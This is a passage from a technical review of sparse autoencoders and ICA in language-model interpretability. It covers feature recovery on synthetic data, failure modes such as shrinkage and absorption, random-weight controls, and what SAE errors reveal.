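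The activations fit this explanation. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one ICA component responded to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents tended to peak on single tokens. This doesn't establish which method comes closer to the features the network uses, because the ICA component may merge several features or the SAE may have split one.

### Consequences for the sparse view

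ICA's results are evidence against the idea that activation vectors consist only of a few Gaussian quantities, because such data would have no strongly non-Gaussian directions. An on/off feature that is active on one token in ten, the threshold for a dense feature, has an excess kurtosis of 5.1. Of the 150 components in the audit, 133 exceeded this value, and the component for "after" in GPT-2 reached 298. High kurtosis shows that a component's largest values are rare, as the sparse and mixed views predict, but not that the component is exactly zero the rest of the time.

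Low kurtosis is harder to interpret. A component for the word "get" in Gemma had an excess kurtosis of only 4.4, which is what an on/off feature would have if it were active on about one token in ten, but "get" is much rarer than that. Interference from many other features is nearly Gaussian and can hide the sparsity of the feature underneath. Negative values are more informative. A sum of independent contributions can have negative excess kurtosis only if at least one contribution has it, and an on/off feature has it only if it is active on between 21% and 79% of inputs. One component in the audit, from an early layer of GPT-2, had a value of −1.1. The annotators could not label it, and the last eleven tokens of context were not enough to reproduce its activation. Both would be true of a signal for position in the text, but the audit did not identify the component as one.

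The components that the annotators could not label clearly or confidently were mostly close to Gaussian. Nine of these 15 had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with one of the other 135. The Gaussian limit may explain this, since ICA would have had too little information to place these axes correctly. The components could also be real dense variables whose meaning is hard to guess from a list of their strongest examples.

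These results don't test for superposition. Standard ICA returns at most m directions for an m-dimensional layer, so it can succeed whether the layer holds exactly m sparse features or many times more. The readable labels also weaken a common argument for superposition. If a set of at most m directions is nearly as interpretable as a much larger dictionary, the interpretability of SAE latents is not evidence that a layer has more features than dimensions. The evidence would have to come from matching each ICA component with one latent and showing that the thousands of latents left over correspond to separate features rather than fragments of the same ones.

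## What sparse autoencoders recover and miss when the true features are known

Unlike standard ICA, an SAE can return more directions than a layer has dimensions, so it could in principle find every feature in superposition. The easiest way to check whether it does is to train it on artificial activation vectors with known feature directions.

In an early test in 2022, researchers drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about five of them, each scaled by a value between 0 and 1. They trained an SAE with 512 latents and an L1 penalty on these vectors, and it recovered almost all of the directions. This surprised them because the loss doesn't include the true features, and they had thought the SAE might find some other dictionary that reconstructed the data well.

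They scored recovery by mean max cosine similarity, which is each true feature's cosine similarity with the closest latent direction, averaged over the features. A perfect dictionary scores 1, while 512 random latents in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19.

The result held only when the L1 penalty was within a range of about a factor of ten. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features also worked, but larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. The experimenters found these settings by comparing the latents with the true features, which nobody can do for a trained language model. The data also suited the method, because they followed the additive model exactly and few features were active at once.

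Other SAEs do much worse on similar data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct L0 on inputs with an average of 20 active features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common. Three newer types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained 67% to 73% of the variance.

### Directions and activations

A latent can have the right direction and still be active on the wrong inputs. SynthSAEBench, the data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, therefore has separate scores for directions and activations. For directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match latents to features one to one, so that no latent counts as the match for two features. For activations, they treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculate the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present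 when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information for a higher score. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the model has features. Each SAE's F1 is averaged over its latents, so it doesn't count the thousands of features that have no latent.

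SAEs that use matching pursuit choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on recovering the true features' directions and activations. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

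### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes latents underestimate their features. Suppose one feature has value a, and a latent with the correct direction reconstructs it with value z. The loss is

(a − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 1, the best value is 1.5, and any feature with a value below 0.5 disappears. The direction is still correct, so a cosine score would not detect the error.

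Bal measured shrinkage by keeping the same latents active on each input and adjusting only their values to reduce the reconstruction error. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the values rose by an average of 22.5%, and the error fell by 91%. For a TopK SAE with about the same L0, the error fell by 65%, but the average value hardly changed. TopK SAEs have no penalty on latent values, so the values can be imprecise, but nothing pushes them too low.

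### Too few active latents

TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage, but the experimenter has to choose how many latents may be active. If the number is too low, the SAE can reduce its error by learning the wrong directions.

Training can favour the wrong directions when an SAE can use too few latents at once. In one example, two perpendicular features always have value 1 when active. Most inputs contain neither, and the rest are split equally between the first alone, the second alone and both together. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. With the correct directions, it misses one feature whenever both are active, for a squared error of 1. Tilting the second latent 32 degrees toward the first feature gives an error of 0.11 when both are active and 0.28 when the second is active alone. This reduces the total error over the three kinds of input from 1 to 0.38.

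Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this in larger examples. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Their first data set had five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first, even though training started from the correct solution. This component had the same sign as the correlation.

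In a second test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 got every latent wrong, and the latents for the most common features were the least accurate. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often choose between SAEs by comparing reconstruction error at the same L0, and here they would have rejected the SAE with the true dictionary.

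An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, though it still learned many correctly. The SAE recovered the features when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with too high an L0 and gradually lowered it to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they started too low and raised it. They also found that the average overlap between latents was smallest at the correct L0, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. Measuring this overlap can help identify the correct L0 when the true features are unknown.

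### Too many active latents

Bal's experiments show how far reconstruction and recovery can diverge when the limit is too loose. The toy network had eight dimensions and 32 features of decreasing importance, each active on 5% of inputs. It stored the 22 most important features and dropped the rest. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activation vectors and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The table gives averages over three runs.

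| Latents active (k) | Reconstruction error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The error at k = 13 is 34 times lower than at k = 4, but the SAE finds only two or three of the 22 features.

This is because 13 active latents are more than enough to reconstruct any vector in eight dimensions. For example, 16 latents that point both ways along any eight perpendicular axes can reconstruct every vector exactly, with at most eight active at once, so low error does not constrain the latents' directions. At k = 4, most dictionaries reconstruct poorly, but the true one does well because more than four of the stored features are active together on only about 0.4% of inputs.

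The 11% estimate is unreliable. When Bal later retrained the SAEs with software settings meant to make the results reproducible, the one with k = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features, even though the first three runs had varied by only about six percentage points. The general trend has more support, since SAEs with an L1 penalty also recovered more features as their L0 fell, from 15% at an L0 of 14.7 to 77% at 4.4. These results come from one small network in a single-author preprint.

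### Matched directions that never fire

Bal also checked whether the matched latents respond to their features. Each test used 500 inputs on which only one feature was active. In the SAE with k = 4, two of the 22 matched latents were never active on these inputs, although both had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 with their feature. Seventeen of the 22 were never active in the SAE with k = 13.

The 17 are 77% of the 22 stored features, although Bal's abstract describes them as 77% of the features that passed the recovery threshold. Only about 11% of the stored features passed, so most of the 17 were latents that didn't match their feature well in the first place. In the retrained SAE, three of the 18 recovered features had latents that were never active.

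A latent can match a feature well by cosine and still fail to track it, because the cosine compares the feature with the latent's decoder direction, while the encoder determines when the latent is active. The decoder direction might be very close to the feature even if the latent's activation is never among the k largest.

The near-perfect matches in the SAE with k = 4 failed for another reason. The toy network had stored features 1 and 8 as an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions. The score ignores the sign, so the same latent was the closest match for both. That latent was active on every input with feature 1, but feature 8 pushed the latent's input below zero and left it inactive. The other failure, with features 0 and 5, had the same cause.

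Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent per shared axis and that better training would not help. But latents can't be negative, so the SAE needs at least one other latent to reconstruct feature 8's side of the axis. Dorrell's analysis of antipodal latents suggests that the best solution is a second latent pointing in the opposite direction. The score would leave out that latent if its match were even slightly less exact. A score that kept the sign would show whether the SAE or the matching procedure had missed feature 8.

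### Absorption

In absorption, a latent for a general feature does not activate on some inputs that have the feature, because the latent for a more specific feature represents both. For example, a latent might activate on words that start with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

Let g be the direction of the general feature and s that of the specific one, at right angles to each other and both of length one. The specific feature only occurs together with the general one, and both have value 1 when active. An SAE with the correct directions needs two latents when both features are present. It can instead learn

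- a general latent with direction g, whose encoder computes ReLU(⟨g − s, h⟩); and
- a specific latent with direction (g + s)/√2, whose encoder computes ReLU(√2⟨s, h⟩).

If only the general feature is present, the first latent has value 1 and the second has value 0. If both features are present, the first latent has value 0 and the second has value √2, which reconstructs g + s exactly. Using one latent instead of two lowers the L1 penalty, as it did with the "red circle" latent.

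A toy experiment with four perpendicular features produced this solution. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, its latent took a value of 1.42 on inputs with both features, and the common feature's latent did not activate. The common feature's latent still had the correct direction, so it would pass any cosine test, but it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained its feature.

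Absorption can also be partial. When the common feature's value varied a little, its latent sometimes activated weakly instead of not activating at all. Strong absorption required a larger sparsity penalty when the rarer feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

Giving the encoder and the decoder the same weights prevented absorption in this experiment, because the general latent then can't have g as its decoder direction and g − s as its encoder weights. Sharing the weights also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, but reconstruction was no longer perfect. Bal notes that Chanin and colleagues had found absorption in SAEs trained on language models, where changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve it.

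Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "absorption" more broadly, for any latent that responds to two or more features. One of their examples has two features and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If the first latent responds more strongly to both features, the second is never active and receives no training signal, and the first settles on a weighted average of the two features' directions. Better solutions exist, but gradient descent can't reach them from there. This may explain why researchers get better results when they restart latents that have stopped responding.

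### Learning combinations

An SAE may also learn frequent combinations, such as "red circle", in place of the features themselves.

In one experiment, each input had one of two colours and one of two shapes. A toy network of width two stored the colours as opposite directions on one axis and the shapes as opposite directions on the other. SAEs trained on its activation vectors mostly learned the four diagonals, each representing one combination of colour and shape. Penalising similar latents did not help.

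Critics replied that the SAE had not failed, because the activation vectors contain no information about the axes the experimenters had in mind. Whether this is right depends on the values of the features. In the first version of the experiment, the colour and the shape always had the same value, so every activation vector lay on one of the diagonals. The four combinations are then the simplest description of the data, and no method could determine from the data that the experimenters had intended a different one.

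In the second version, the two values varied independently between 0 and 1, so the activation vectors filled a square with sides parallel to the original axes. The coordinates along those axes are independent and not Gaussian, so ICA could recover the axes from the data. The SAEs learned the diagonals anyway, even more consistently than before. If an SAE with four latents reconstructs the data exactly, its average L1 penalty is 1 with the original axes and about 0.94 with the diagonals, so the diagonals give a lower loss.

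Inputs that contain only a colour or only a shape favour the original axes, since a diagonal dictionary needs two latents to represent a single feature. By the same calculation, the original axes have the lower penalty once such inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. When the experimenters raised the share to 75%, the SAEs found the true features more often but still not reliably. The remaining failures probably come from the training process rather than the loss.

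### When theory predicts recovery

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE recovers the true features in general. They analysed a simplified SAE with the same weights in its encoder and decoder, no offsets and no L1 penalty. The features are independent and equally sparse, and the layer stores them as h = Wf. Their first result is that if the feature directions form antipodal pairs or polygons, an SAE that uses the true directions as its dictionary has the lowest possible loss. Its estimates of the features are then

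f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf)

An SAE can estimate feature values wrongly even when it has the right feature directions. Suppose the first of three features has its own dimension and the other two form an antipodal pair. If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE's estimates are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature is the strongest, but its estimate is lower than the first's. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking, though interference causes it, not the L1 penalty. When three features with directions 120 degrees apart have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the estimates are 0.3, 0 and 0.

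These errors are only partly due to the SAE. In the first example, the pair contributes only the difference 1.0 − 0.8 to the activation vector, so no decoder could recover the two values. In the second, feature values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation vector. A decoder that searched for the sparsest explanation would return those values and so find two of the three features, while the SAE finds one.

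The second result is that if no two directions have a positive overlap, the true dictionary is optimal and the SAE recovers the features as they become extremely rare. Interference then hardly matters, as in the toy models, because features are almost never active together. Cui and colleagues also claim that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

These results cover less than they seem to. A space of m dimensions has room for at most 2m directions without any positive overlap, so the positive result applies only to layers with up to two features per dimension. Two of the claims also appear to be too strong:

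- The true dictionary is not quite optimal for three directions 120 degrees apart. If two of the features both have value 1, the SAE returns only half of the activation vector, so slightly larger weights would lower the average error.
- The solution is not unique for two antipodal pairs in a plane. Any other pair of perpendicular axes, with one latent for each direction, reconstructs every vector perfectly too. An L1 penalty would settle the choice in favour of the true axes when features are rare, but the analysis leaves it out.

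Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment outside these conditions, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. As the features became rarer, each latent responded to fewer of them, consistent with the theory. The team then gave neurons with higher variance more weight in the loss, to improve recovery when features are less rare. This brought the latents closer to the true feature values, with about the same reconstruction error.

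Tang and colleagues extended the theory to SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. They show that, for extremely rare features, the loss is close to its minimum exactly when the SAE perfectly reconstructs each feature when that feature is active alone. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee recovery of the true features either, because a dictionary of arbitrary perpendicular axes and their opposites also meets it.

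Recovery is possible in practice with many more features per dimension. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes a training method that gives each group of latents a target for how often they should be active. The method recovered nearly all of the 4,096 features in 128-dimensional artificial data. Each input contained only three features, so a given feature was present in fewer than one input in a thousand.

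### When some true features are dense

Density alone does not prevent an SAE from recovering a feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE with the correct L0 exactly recovered five features that were each active on 40% of inputs, four times the usual threshold for a dense feature. But those features were perpendicular and equally common, so the test did not include superposition or the mixture of dense and sparse features that the mixed view describes.

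The known failures suggest that sparse autoencoders are especially likely to recover dense features poorly. The latents for the most common features were damaged most when the L0 was too low. Absorption should also be more likely, because it requires a specific feature that occurs only together with a general one, and every other feature occurs only together with a feature that is always active. The damage from absorption may be limited, since several sparse latents are usually active at once and their sum would overshoot if each carried the whole dense feature.

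When some features were more common than others, all the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* captured only the most common ones. An SAE trained on a mixture of dense and sparse features might therefore learn the dense ones but blend them with others, and miss many of the sparse ones.

Several benchmarks include dense features, but their overall scores say little about them:

- In SynthSAEBench, a few badly learned dense features would hardly affect an F1 averaged over 4,096 latents.
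- *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) uses 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, some active on 2% of inputs and others on 20%. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 99% of the variance, but Bal's SAEs show that this is compatible with poor recovery.
- *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a long-tailed distribution of rates with a cap at 1, so its most common features can be active on every input if the distribution is steep enough.
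- *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a constant vector to sparse artificial data. This component is always present but never varies, so the SAE's offset can represent it without using any latents.

There seems to be no direct test of the mixed model yet. Such a test would combine a few continuous quantities that vary on every input with thousands of sparse features in superposition, and score the two groups separately. If the continuous quantities were Gaussian, the test should score the subspace they span instead of their individual directions.

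## What sparse decompositions show about trained language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activation vectors, how easy its latents are to explain, and whether editing them changes the model's behaviour as expected. SAEs often do well on these tests. But an SAE's loss or architecture forces it to return a sparse code for any data, so the code's sparsity is not evidence that the model's features are sparse. It is useful to compare the SAE's test results with those of an SAE trained on data that has no sparse features.

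### Sparse codes for data without sparse features

SAEs can fit even structureless data fairly well. Suppose the activation vectors are Gaussian and vary equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B. Take 73,728 latents with random directions, and for each vector use the 160 that have the largest inner products with it. Their squared inner products are about ten times the average for a random direction. Added up over the 160 latents, they come to a share A of the vector's squared length:

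A ≈ 160 × 10/2,304 ≈ 0.69

If the 160 directions were perpendicular, they would explain a fraction A = 69% of the variance. Interference between them reduces this to A/(1 + A), or about 41%. A fixed set of 160 directions would explain only 7%. The SAE does better because it can pick a different set for every vector, and the choice carries information.

An SAE may therefore reconstruct activations better than PCA with the same number of active entries even if the data has no sparse features. Delisle and Tan's SAEs also outperformed an adaptive version of PCA, which is a stricter comparison.

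The objective can also favour a large dictionary when the data have little structure. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues with data from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

Explained variance can also be high when the fit is poor outside one dominant direction, as it was for DINOv2. The gap was even larger in Qwen-2.5-7B, where Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

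### SAEs with random directions

The experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested how much an SAE's scores depend on what it has learned. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on 500 million tokens:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the latents kept random directions, and training adjusted only the encoder and offsets.
- In the nearly frozen version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
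- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stayed random, and training adjusted the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing scores come from the SAEBench concept test that Liu and Han also used, here with the best one or five latents. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

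| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The researchers also had a language model describe 200 latents from each SAE, then tested how accurately the descriptions predicted which texts would activate each latent. The accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the nearly frozen one.

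The paper concludes that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, but no single restricted version did so on every test. Its headline comparison takes the probing score from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the nearly frozen one. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and scored significantly higher on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. In the other two layers, every version scored near 0.5 on editing, including the fully trained one, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

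"Nearly frozen" latents can also learn more than the term implies. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it while keeping 0.8 with its starting direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Raising the required similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the maximum possible similarity to the feature to 0.31. This change reduced the explained variance to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681.

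When the decoder is frozen, its directions are random, but the encoder is still trained. Explanations and probes depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so good scores on these tests do not require good decoder directions. The frozen encoder is a harder test of interpretability, and only about 30% of its latents had a description score above 0.7.

These controls still undermine the common argument that high interpretability and probing scores are a sign that an SAE has found the model's feature directions, because SAEs with random directions can get similar scores. Reconstruction separates the versions better, but random directions still do surprisingly well. The frozen decoder in the table took its directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. A frozen decoder with evenly spread directions explained 43% of the variance, close to the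 41% calculated above for structureless data. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

### SAEs on random transformers

SAEs can also find interpretable latents in a transformer with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then explained 100 latents per SAE. They scored each explanation by having the language model use it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

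In the larger models, trained and randomised transformers had similar scores. Scores fell to near chance in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests where the interpretable latents come from. A randomised transformer still receives the same vector each time a given token appears. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most 4,096, so the token identities are sparse features with overlapping directions before the network computes anything. Heap and colleagues point out that a linear layer preserves this structure. If the input is Wf plus some noise, multiplying it by a weight matrix M gives

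M(Wf + noise) = (MW)f + M(noise)

The sparse values f are the same as before, and only their directions have changed. Random networks with ReLUs may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random ReLU network, SAEs could describe its outputs sparsely almost as easily for Gaussian inputs as for sparse ones. Heap and colleagues left open which effect explains the results for transformers.

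Trained and randomised models did differ in what their latents represented. In the randomised models, a typical latent responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Scores also distinguished trained from random models better for small models, which fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer model.

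The SAEs in these experiments probably found real sparse structure, but it came from the text. A trained network has to represent that structure too, which supports the sparse view for token identities. The results are only weak evidence about whether the quantities a network learns to compute are sparse. Latents that depend on context are better evidence for that than an average interpretability score.

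### Different latents from different seeds

If SAEs found a model's own features, retraining one from a different random start should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents recurred in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing the latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses.

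Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. The average latent recurred in about 75% of runs. Many recurred in nearly all runs, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

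The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Explanations of the unstable latents also tended to be more superficial, and 39% of them mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The individual latents changed between runs, but they spanned a similar subspace every time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs describe the same part of activation space along different axes. The researchers reproduced this pattern in artificial data whose features lay in a low-dimensional subspace. The SAEs found the subspace but not the individual features, as the theory predicts for several Gaussian quantities.

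The unstable latents could be rare features that the SAE had too little data or too few latents to separate. A typical one was active on fewer than one token in 500, and their directions had an effective rank of about 60% of GPT-2's width, or more than 450 dimensions. Both results are evidence against the unstable latents representing a few dense variables.

Delisle and Tan's results in GPT-2 are compatible with these findings, since importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation across their whole dictionaries. The 50 latents with the largest ablation effects were nevertheless among the least reproducible, because several dozen latents together reconstruct one dominant direction. Removing that direction before training raised the recurrence of the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but recurrence across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%,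 so most of the instability has other causes.

### What each type of SAE assumes

Each type of SAE favours a particular kind of code. An L1 penalty favours latents for combinations such as "red circle". TopK keeps the same number of latents active on every input, while BatchTopK lets the number vary. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero, on the assumption that a cutoff can separate the presence of a feature from interference. All four use a linear reading of the activation vector to determine which latents are active, then rebuild the vector by adding fixed directions, so they have to cover a curved shape with many latents that each represent a small part of it.

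The choice of SAE type can change the latents a great deal while barely changing the fit. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 and raised the recurrence of its top 50 latents across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%. The L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. We therefore can't tell from the fit which dictionary is closer to the network's own features. We can't tell from the L1 version's greater consistency either, because a penalty that favors one solution will make separate runs agree whether or not the network uses that solution.

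Even the assumption that features add up linearly may not be necessary for interpretable latents. In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Armaan Abraham put extra nonlinear layers before and after the sparse layer of an SAE. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the latents of these deeper SAEs were at least as easy to explain as those of an ordinary one. Abraham argues that this would be surprising if SAEs worked only because the additive model is correct, since the extra layers could easily have scrambled clean linear features. But he also suggests that the extra layers might just group features that occur together and then separate them again. The deeper SAEs had more latents that never activated, which makes the comparison less reliable.

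### The part that SAEs leave unexplained

An SAE's errors could show what its assumptions leave out. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted a linear map from the activation vector h to the SAE's error, e = h − ĥ. On new activation vectors, the map predicted the error with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. A separate linear function predicted the squared length of the error with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95.

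Some of this predictability is unavoidable. If the decoder is the best possible one for the latents' activations, the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction. It follows that

R² ≥ (variance of e)/(variance of h)

If an SAE leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, its error must therefore have an R² of at least 0.25, whatever the data. The R² equals this minimum when the SAE leaves the same share unexplained in every direction, and reaches 1 when the SAE ignores some directions and reconstructs the others perfectly. The paper averages R² over the entries of the vector, so the minimum applies only roughly to its figures.

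The paper summarises the R² as about one half. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, a formula fitted to SAEs with N latents gives the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708/N^0.317

This is about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. An R² of one half is well above both, so these SAEs seem to miss some directions much more than others.

On the sparse view, the predictable part of the error could come from features missing from the dictionary. A linear function can recover such features from the activation vector. A larger dictionary should leave fewer of them out, and the R² did fall for wider SAEs. But a dense component that the SAE only partly reconstructs would also be linearly predictable.

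The rest of the error is harder to explain by missing latents. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. If the formula holds for much larger dictionaries, about 19% of the variance will remain unexplained however many latents the SAE has. The researchers propose that activation vectors contain a dense component spread over many dimensions. This component would differ from the few dense directions that other researchers found in Gemma, which SAEs can reconstruct with a few dense latents.

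Sparse features could also explain the error. If several hundred features are active on a typical token, an SAE that can use only 60 latents has to leave most of them out, however wide its dictionary is. Consistent with this, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict shrank when the SAE could use more latents at once. But more latents would also make a dense component easier to reconstruct, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

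Shi and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error. These SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the rest, and the latents for the rest were harder to interpret. This weakly supports a difference in kind between the two parts. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

### What trained dictionaries do better

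Defenders of SAEs can reply that random controls fail on more demanding tests. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers trained on chess moves, where the positions of the pieces are known. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board from their latents, compared with 0.01 on a randomly initialised transformer. Linear probes trained with the correct answers scored 0.98, so the SAEs recovered much of the information but not all.

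The study also shows how easily a test can overstate success. In an early layer where probes found little information about the board, the SAEs still scored 0.52, because many pieces were on their starting squares. Leaving those squares out reduced the score to 0.01.

Interventions can also distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Makelov and colleagues used the same kind of recipient-naming task as Cunningham and colleagues to test whether changing a few latents could make GPT-2 small name someone else. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE whose decoder was frozen at its random starting values did much worse on this test than trained SAEs.

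*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random encoder that has 131,072 latents and the same average number active as the SAE. On one biomedical matching task, where a score of 1 would mean that the correct match always ranked first, the trained SAE scored 0.815 and the random encoder scored 0.711. Both scores were computed with the same extra weight for rare latents.

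These results show that trained dictionaries capture something that random ones do not, but are less informative about sparsity. A chessboard is a set of 64 variables that always have a value, because each square is either empty or holds a particular piece. An SAE can represent those values with latents that are each rarely active. Its success in chess is therefore compatible with either a compositional code or thousands of separate sparse features.

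An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, also described by Shi and colleagues, supports a sparse code more directly, without using an SAE. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a direction from how small changes in the activation vector affect the probability of producing that token. This gave more directions than the layer had dimensions. They then approximated the vector for a concept with a sparse combination of these directions, which captured only 6% to 7% of its variance. Replacing this component with another concept's put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the vector instead. A sparse component can therefore affect the output more than the rest of the vector, even when it captures much less of the variance. However, the model is proprietary, and nobody seems to have replicated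 the result.

SAEs have done less well against simpler methods. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison in which prompting, fine-tuning and simple probes were better at steering models and detecting concepts. In another, probes that used SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations, including when data were scarce or the labels contained errors. But a probe trained on the correct labels for one concept could outperform even a perfect list of features, so these comparisons mainly test how useful SAEs are.

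### A comparison with Gaussian data

A more direct test would fit the same SAE to real activation vectors and to artificial ones that have the same mean and covariance but no sparse features. If μ is the mean and C the covariance matrix of the real vectors, each artificial vector is

g = μ + C^(1/2)ε

where ε is a list of m independent draws from a standard Gaussian. PCA gives the same directions and variances for both data sets, apart from sampling error. The researcher would train SAEs of the same type and width on equal numbers of vectors and compare the reconstruction error at several values of L0.

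If the errors were about equal, the covariance alone could account for how well the SAE fits. A much lower error on the real vectors would show that they contain structure beyond their covariance that an SAE can use. Suppose a layer of width 768 holds 16,384 equally common, independent features with evenly spread directions, and an average of 34 are active at a time. The true dictionary reconstructs every vector perfectly with the same average number of active latents. The Gaussian copy varies almost equally in every direction, and the calculation used earlier for random latents gives only about 31% explained variance at the same L0 and width. A trained SAE could do somewhat better on the copy, but the gap between the copy and the real vectors should still be large.

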